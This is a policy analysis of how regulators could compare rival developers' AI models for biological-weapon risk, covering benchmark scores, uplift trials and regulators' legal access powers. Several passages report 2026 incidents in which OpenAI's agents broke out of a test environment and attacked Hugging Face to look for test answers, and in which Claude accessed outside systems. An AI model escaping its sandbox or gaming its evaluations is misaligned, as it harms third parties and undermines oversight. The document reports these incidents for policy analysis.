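Within about three months in 2025, three developers reported that one of their models might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was the first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which combine filters against help with weapons of mass destruction and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model had reached the threshold or if the company could not yet place it far enough below. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic later explained that test scores had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out help to people with basic science backgrounds.

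The scores came from several kinds of test. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers probing by experts, long virology tasks, sets of biology questions and uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, describes the main trial. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The trial therefore measured planning on paper, not laboratory work. Of the seven developers the institute compared, only Anthropic had run such a trial.

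In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* calls this precautionary, since the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran outside tests, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the model performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had not rated High. The agent's scores on these tests therefore did not justify the stricter rating, though its new tools may have.

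Google issued its warning on 1 August, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model may have reached an "early warning alert threshold" for help to people with few resources. The article overstated this by also describing it as crossing a critical threshold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert means that a model may reach a critical level before Google's next tests. Google was therefore warning about the near future, while Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure about their current models.

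Anthropic's threshold also described the people it covered by their education, while Google's described them by their resources. A trained virologist with no money therefore fits Google's wording better than Anthropic's.

The timing suggests that the finding carried over, much as hacking ability appeared at OpenAI about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But "we can't rule it out" reflects the limits of a company's tests as well as its model's abilities. A set of questions that is too easy to show that one model is safe will also be too easy for every model that is as good. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for the others to admit the same doubt.

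### Where the two companies stood in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) each place the company's model between a lower and a higher threshold.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. It treats Astra as High. | Critical: help to an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. It judges that Astra falls short. |
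| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having this ability. | CB-2: replacing the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons. It judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short. |

More than a year after the first warnings, findings that a model falls below a threshold are still uncertain. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

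The higher thresholds look alike, but a model could cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the change by the tracker ConductAtlas. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that could stand in for world-leading specialists, and called this a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He seems to be right, since a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

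In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model like that might have crossed the old CB-2, and it might cross OpenAI's Critical level if the help extended to new threats. Because these thresholds are worded differently, a regulator could not tell from Anthropic's "not crossed" what OpenAI would have concluded about the same model.

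### Why biology is harder to compare than hacking

A computer can check the outcome of a hacking test, such as whether a model took control of a network. Biological harm, however, depends on a person obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and recovering from mistakes. Testers cannot let anyone attempt this, so they use harmless substitutes and argue about how well these represent the real task.

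Companies therefore start from a theory about what stops most people. OpenAI's theory is that one of the main obstacles is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down, so it tests whether a model can answer questions about experiments that went wrong. A regulator could put the same questions to every rival's model within days.

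But how much a model helps depends partly on the user's skill, and a question set doesn't measure that. A novice may not know what to ask, or may misread the reply. Anthropic's testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

Expert panels have their own problems, including disagreement about the same model. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0, nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. If a regulator used one panel for Anthropic's model and another for OpenAI's, it could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the panels. It would do better to have the same people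 rate both models without knowing which was which. Biologists who had rated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored the newer model the same or lower, although Anthropic considers it generally more capable.

Anthropic also reported a planning exercise in which teams of a biologist and a language-model specialist designed a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. This suggests that the model narrowed the gap in expertise, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

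MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the CB-2 finding, singles out Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are a bigger obstacle for a regulator, which would have to repeat them for every rival.

### One virology test, several scores

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the closest thing to a common measure across developers' models. Major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and many include images. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio gave questions to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%.

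| Model | Who ran the test, and how | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Listed by TakeOverBench | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, updated version (older version) | 55% (59%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, updated version (older version) | 59% (56%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, updated version | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, refusals counted as wrong | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, refusals counted as right | 63.1% |
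| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio, refusals left out | 57.8% |

When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped ranks. Anthropic does not consider the score differences meaningful, which is reasonable given how small they are, but a regulator that ranked companies by such scores could reverse its ranking by updating its software.

The method from the last sections gives a 90% interval for the difference between Astra's and Mythos 5.1's scores, assuming that Anthropic used the same 322 questions and that each answer is independent of the others. If refusals count as wrong, the interval runs from 9 points below Mythos 5.1 to 4 points above it. If they count as right, it runs from 1 point below to 11 above. At a 10-point margin, Astra is non-inferior to Mythos 5.1 under both rules, but equivalent to it only when refusals count as wrong.

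The two companies' best models seem to perform similarly on virology questions, but this is little evidence of how dangerous either one is, because both companies' models passed their cutoffs long ago. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average of 22.1% as notable. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A rival's model that scored 25% would pass Anthropic's cutoff but not OpenAI's.

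OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests for its High level, and the others give a less uniform picture.

| Test | Experts' line | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT, 322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
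| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused another 16 or gave safe but incomplete answers. Its score is well below the experts' line if those 16 count as wrong, but well above it if they count as right. OpenAI counts them as right to get a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. This rule would distort comparisons between rivals' models, because a company could make its model look more dangerous by training it to refuse. Leaving the refusals out, as SecureBio did, is fairer only if the refused questions are no harder than the rest.

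It is better to test a version of each model with the refusals trained out, which developers call a helpful-only model, though these versions are imperfect too. For several tests, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot that still occasionally refused or underperformed, and it suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in that snapshot.

Even tests with the same name and supplier can produce opposite verdicts. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave OpenAI and Anthropic a task on predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly. OpenAI's version supplies 5,000 labelled examples, and Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. Anthropic's main version supplies no labelled examples, and a model passes if it beats a simple use of a public protein model, which Mythos 5.1 did. Astra also beat a simple use of that kind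 of public model, which scored 0.288 on OpenAI's version. The opposite verdicts come from the companies' different thresholds, not from any visible difference in ability.

For the lower thresholds, a regulator could still treat one company's doubt about its own model as a reason to restrict rivals' models. If the harm would be ten times as bad as a mistaken restriction, a 9% chance that a rival's model has the ability is enough to justify restricting it. The chance is probably at least that high for a model that matches Opus 5.5 or Astra on virology questions, unless the regulator has good evidence that such scores don't lead to real help.

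### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on that point comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI models, compared with 6.6% of the group without them (consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76).

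A gap of one person is too small to show whether AI help made a difference. Hong and colleagues combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that people with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help could have done anything from lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Participants could use leading models from several developers, so the result describes the assistance available in mid-2025 as a whole and can't be divided among the companies. If one company's model was much more useful than the others but few participants relied on it, the average would not reveal it. The trial did not compare the models with each other, so it could not have shown that a finding about Anthropic's model applies to Google's.

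Hong and colleagues' trial bears on the warnings of 2025, since it tested models of the same generation. A large, obvious effect would have replaced the companies' doubt with a finding, and a narrow interval around 1 would have removed much of that doubt. The trial found neither. Its result is also more than a year behind the latest models, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

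A trial that compared rivals' models would have to be far larger and would take months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial needs about 318 people in each group. If two companies' models both produced that 13.2%, showing that one model's completion rate was no more than 5 percentage points below the other's would take about 567 people per model, or more than 1,100 for a single pair of companies. Scoring individual tasks or partial progress would reduce these numbers, but those measures are further from the harm.

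### Do abilities rise together?

Because uplift trials are expensive, a regulator would be tempted to infer the biological ability of a rival's model from its general ability. There is good reason to think this works roughly, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this tendency when it combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch found that one general factor accounts for much of the variation between models. It also found a smaller pattern that distinguishes Anthropic's models, which are relatively strong at tasks that involve using tools and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

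Epoch left open whether skills rise together because they share a basis or because developers work on every benchmark at once. If they share a basis, a company can hardly build a generally capable model that is poor at virology. But if the cause is developers' effort, a company that doesn't work on virology could fall behind there while keeping up elsewhere.

The correlation also looks stronger than it is for this purpose, because it covers models released over several years, from weak to strong. As an illustration, suppose general ability and biology scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all of them. A regulator tests rivals near the frontier, whose general ability might vary only a third as much. If the unexplained part of the biology scores stays the same size, the correlation among these models is

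0.9 × ⅓ / √((0.9 × ⅓)² + (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 0.57

General ability would then explain about a third of the variation in biology scores. It would still distinguish a leading model from a two-year-old one but would be a poor guide to which of today's leading models is best at biology.

OpenAI's results for Astra fit this. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, Astra got the highest VCT score SecureBio has recorded, but it scored about the same as Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on another question set (61.6% against 67.6%). It did better than Sol at rebuilding published AI models for biology, reaching 83% of the published performance compared with Sol's 69%, but that work is largely programming.

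Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on Anthropic's own capability index, at 167.9 and 169.1. Yet Anthropic (2026) estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is much less able to help develop new weapons, and releases it with lighter biological safeguards. If two models from one company can be this close in general capability and differ this much in biology, so can two models from different companies.

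Different training aims are one likely reason that a biology finding may not carry over to a rival's model. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi argues that Opus 5 is weaker at hacking and dangerous biology than expected from its other results, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. The developer of a rival model with a similar general score may not have avoided it.

Anthropic does carry findings over between its own models, but only from stronger models to weaker ones. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 fall below CB-2 because stronger models do, and it tested Haiku 5.5's biology with automated tests alone. The inference is sensible for a company that trained all the models and knows how they differ, but it isn't foolproof, since Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. For a regulator comparing different companies' models,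 the safe approach would be to clear a rival's model without a full trial only if it scored well below a cleared model on every relevant biology test.

### Removing biology from the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous biology from the text a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data filtered to remove texts on topics that could help with biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

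The strongest argument against inferring a model's biology ability from its general scores is that developers can filter training data to remove dangerous biology knowledge while preserving general ability. A filtered model with an excellent general score could answer almost no questions about dangerous viruses, while an unfiltered rival with the same score could answer many.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. A user who can find the right papers, or a model that can search for them, could therefore recover some of what the filter removed. Filtering might lower a model's score on closed-book questions more than it reduces the help the model gives someone who has those papers. Nobody has shown how well filtering works for models hundreds of times larger, which can piece together more from general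 biology.

A regulator should probably give a company credit for filtering its training data when biology tests that allow web search confirm that the filtering worked. A company's claim that it filtered its data is weak evidence by itself, because filters vary in how much they miss.

### What OpenAI found when it compared gpt-oss with its rivals

The closest thing to a direct comparison of different developers' models on dangerous biology is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which informed OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, the team tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. They then compared it with OpenAI's o3 and with open-weight models from other developers, including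 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3 in biology. It might have raised the level of biological ability among open models, but only slightly. OpenAI reported that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss.

This seems to support carry-over, since several developers working separately had reached about the same level. But OpenAI gave its own model special training and tested the rivals' models without it, so the tests probably missed more of what the rivals' models could do.

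OpenAI had something to gain from the result, as a company usually does when it finds its rivals capable. But the uneven effort made gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than equal effort would have, so the finding that they were close is fairly credible.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI treated o3 as a safe reference point because it had rated that model below High. But less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the agent scored about the same as o3 on its tests. If the scores determine the rating, o3 should have been High too, and scoring lower than o3 shows that a model is below High only if the gap is large enough. If OpenAI treated the agent as High because of its tools, o3's scores without those tools are the wrong reference for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can add a browser and other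 tools.

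## What access and legal powers would a regulator need?

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer, Moonshot, hosted the model. They published the result as preliminary. A regulator that must decide whether to halt a company can't rely on whatever access the company offers.

### What the developer would have to hand over

The regulator needs access to the most capable version of the model, which is often not the one on sale. A company may also have a newer checkpoint, a less restricted version for approved customers, and a model that only its own staff use. If the company could choose which one to submit, it would have a reason to choose the weakest.

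The regulator needs a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals distort the score, as GPT-6 Astra's refusals did on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. It needs the ordinary version only if it also wants to judge the safeguards.

A regulator would need enough computing capacity to run its tests. Ninety attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, could use 9 billion tokens. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how fast outsiders can query a model may prevent them from getting statistically reliable results. A rule could require the developer to reserve capacity, and the regulator could pay for it.

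The regulator also needs the developer's harness and test results. OpenAI's settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and outsiders had not found them. The developer's results show whether the regulator has more work to do, as it would if, for example, the developer got a 60% success rate and the regulator got 35%. Testers have often had to accept less. In one evaluation, METR had only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

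### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues' paper sorts these demands into three access levels, based on published evaluations and on what researchers do with open-weight models. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the tester can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send it prompts and read its answers and reasoning, use different checkpoints and a version without refusals, and switch filters off | System prompt, available tools, dangerous topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, and brief statements about its own tests | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities |
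| AL2 ("grey-box") | Train it further on the tester's own data, change how it picks each word, and see the probability it gave to each | How it ran its own tests, and the settings it uses in its products | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Inspect and alter its internal workings, and train it towards any goal the tester chooses | Full test reports and transcripts, the design of its harness, and a detailed breakdown of its training data | The best available estimate of the model's limits, and a check on the developer's claims |

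The word probabilities at AL2 can save a lot of testing. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time, a tester who can only read answers may need hundreds of attempts to see it once, whereas a tester with the probabilities can read the 1% directly. This works for short answers, but to find out how often a model completes a 32-step attack, the tester still has to run the attack.

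If a model succeeds at a dangerous task when tested with AL1 access, that is enough to bind the company, because it shows that the model has the ability. Deeper access matters mostly when the model fails, because the tester then has to work out whether more effort would have changed the result.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in capability when a decision about release depends on the evaluation. Models under a shared pause would fit that description, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. They think developers can clearly provide AL2. A regulator starting now would therefore probably have only AL2 access when making decisions that call for AL3.

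The paper infers current practice from public documents, so some evaluators may already have had more access than it records.

### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra before releasing the model. A rival at the same stage would also have been preparing an unreleased model, and a regulator that could test only public models would have missed it. GPT-5.5 was such a model in April.

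An unreleased model can also do harm. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or a company could use it to speed up its own research, the danger behind Anthropic's "highly capable" condition. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent audits of AI companies cover internal use. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

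A rule that stopped only releases would let a company continue using the dangerous model privately, perhaps to build a better one.

A regulator can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists, so the law could require developers to declare their most capable internal model whenever any company reports a threshold finding. To check the declarations, the regulator could use evidence that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, including staff interviews and records of how a company allocates its computing. A company would need to explain a huge training run that produced no declared model, but the regulator shouldn't assume deceit, because training runs fail fairly often.

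A company could reasonably object that its internal models change all the time and that submitting each one would be unworkable. The regulator could limit the burden by requiring only one model, on a date it sets, but the finding would then apply only to that date.

Developers can evidently provide this kind of access when they want to. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, and that Apollo's access includes some unreleased models. They examine whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works, but none of them is comparing the models' abilities with those of a rival's models.

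### European Union: broad powers, used so far to ask questions

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator considered here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can use this power to investigate systemic risks as well as to check compliance with the Act, so a finding at one company could plausibly justify testing its rivals.

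The Commission's AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also set up a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

After the summer's test incidents, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent more specific questions in early November, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Learning of incidents this way is a poor start for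 an agency that might one day have to know about every rival's unreleased models.

Some outlets called the October requests an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article relaying Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations might open in December or January, but that the Commission says it has only requested information so far. There is no public sign that the Commission has used its power to test a model.

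The Commission's authority over internal models is in dispute. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Lawyers contested whether the Act covered the summer's incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

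Under the official's interpretation, the Commission could ask about the Hugging Face attack but might be unable to test a rival's model that had stayed safely inside the company. Stan may therefore be overstating the power by describing it as covering models before release. Newsit reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If courts accepted that argument, a company with one model on the European market might also be held responsible for its unreleased models.

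### United States: voluntary tests and an involuntary shutdown

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The early agreements gave CAISI's parent institute access to major new models before and after release, but did not require the institute to publish results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

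In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners.

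The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also covers only hacking, so it would not help after a finding that a model has dangerous biological capabilities.

Stanciuc describes the voluntary framework the White House completed in August as an invitation that companies may decline. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

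There are good reasons to keep the hacking tasks secret, but a secret threshold would make it hard to explain to a company why it had lost the right to sell its model. The NSA would also be applying a standard it had set itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from developers, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. Judges or lawyers with security clearance could hear appeals, though this is not part of the proposal.

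CAISI has become weaker during 2026. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A longer version of the same Associated Press story, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, adds that the center has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people quoted there think closeness to the president could bring the center more money and influence. That closeness could also make it harder to publish a finding against a politically favoured company.

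In September, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on controls and audits. The commitments are voluntary, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests they could gradually influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

In one case, the US government used compulsion. A June order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch off both models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department.

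The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Lawyers writing for Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

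The US government may therefore be able to stop a company from offering a model while having no clear power to make it submit the model for testing. This makes mistakes more likely, because officials can act on a suspicion more easily than they can check it. Export controls are also poorly suited to a shared pause because they regulate who gets a technology. A company could comply while continuing to train the model and use it with American staff.

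Congress could change this. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft that covers security testing, but neither is law.

### Britain: the best-known tester, without a right to test

UK AISI has experienced testers, but it needs developers' consent to access anything they haven't released. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies building the most powerful models, but no bill to do so seems to have reached Parliament. The EU can demand access to a model, though it has not yet publicly tested any.

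| | European Union | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand documents | Yes, for models on the EU market | No general power | No specific power |
| Demand access for testing | Yes, for models on the EU market | No, by agreement only | No, by agreement only |
| Test internal models | Disputed | By agreement | By agreement |
| Penalise a refusal | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | No |
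| Stop a company offering a model | Yes, in the EU | Used once, through export controls | No specific power |

### If a developer refuses, or is based abroad

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model, but the maximum for a large developer is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' sales. Paying the fine could be cheaper than allowing the test if the company expected to fail and then lose more than an eighth of its sales over a three-month halt. The power to keep its models off the European market is a much stronger threat.

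A shared rule could avoid much of this by restricting a company until testing clears it. The company would then gain nothing by refusing to be tested, and the regulator wouldn't need to treat refusal as an admission that the company's model has the capability. By the earlier calculation, a 9% chance of the capability can be enough to justify a restriction. If a company refuses testing to protect its trade secrets, that chance stays roughly the same, and for a leading developer it is likely to be above 9%.

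In the US and Britain, companies face no penalty for declining to take part in testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American framework would have gaps if major developers stayed out. Companies have joined anyway, partly because they want good relations with governments, but none expected a test result to halt its business.

A foreign developer is harder to reach. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU that offer models in it, and normally requires them to appoint a representative there. A company that doesn't care about European customers can ignore the Commission. Moonshot, for example, could keep an internal model in China that no Western regulator has the legal power to test. Restricting chip sales to Moonshot might put pressure on it but would not reveal what the model could do.

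Open-weight models are an exception. Once a developer publishes the weights, any regulator can download them, remove the refusals and train the model further without asking permission. This is nearly AL3 access, though the regulator still knows little about the training data or the developer's tests. For Kimi K3, downloading the weights would have removed the hosting problem, but UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release them. Waiting would have allowed a better test, but by then nobody could have recalled the model.

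### Trade secrets and models without safeguards

Companies reasonably worry that testers will leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out features of the model's design, and that a tester who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A regulator comparing rivals would face the same risk because it would hold several competitors' secrets. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

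The usual reply to concerns about exposing trade secrets is that other industries already manage this risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI developer can keep the model's parameters on its own servers while testers use the model through an interface. Accounts can expire automatically, each tester can see only what the job requires, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a room at the company. The regulator can keep the scores to itself and tell other companies only whether a rival is bound by the rules.

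If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can record every task the regulator sets. A company facing a halt would learn the test and could train its next checkpoint to fail it. A legal ban on keeping or using those records would help, as would new tasks. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that neither side can inspect, might eventually solve this, but Charnock and colleagues say they still need to become more efficient for large computations.

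A version of the model without safeguards is dangerous because a malicious tester could use it to plan an attack. But the developer's own employees already use that version. Giving a few vetted outsiders access through a monitored interface would probably add little risk, and much less than sending copies of the weights to several agencies.

A stronger objection is that ordinary cyber evaluations got out of control in summer 2026. OpenAI's agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had accessed other organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet, according to Hardwareluxx. Government testing isn't necessarily safer, since Virkkunen's list of organisations that had incidents included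 independent evaluators as well as developers, according to Punto Informatico. A regulator that tests several companies' best hacking models would need test networks with no internet connection, like those UK AISI used for Zero Energy, and clear rules on who is liable if a model escapes.

### Evaluators who need the companies' goodwill

Most outside evaluators get access through private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also chose the organisations in the new agreements. ITPro reports that one evaluator's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. These arrangements are fine for improving OpenAI's safety, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether to impose billions in costs on a rival.

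Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want governments to create a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The regulator could pay for testing by collecting a levy from every large developer and spending it regardless of the test results.

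Taxpayers fund UK AISI, but it still depends on developers for future access, which gives it some reason to avoid embarrassing findings or disputes about publication. There is no evidence that this has changed its results, and its reports on OpenAI's safeguards have been blunt. But none of its results has yet stopped a company from selling a model. If its results could block sales, a developer that disliked a finding could refuse the next test unless the law gave the regulator a right to run it.

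## How long would the testing take?

Even a regulator with a full legal right to test would probably need between a week and most of a year, judging by the record from 2025 and 2026. The time would depend mainly on whether a suitable test already exists.

The table shows how long UK AISI took to publish hacking results after each model's release.

| Model | Public release | Published result | Lag |
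| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30 April | about a week |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July (preliminary), 12 August (updated) | 7 days, then 20 more |
| GPT-6 Astra, on Zero Energy | September | 1 December | about three months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy | mid-November | 1 December | about two weeks |

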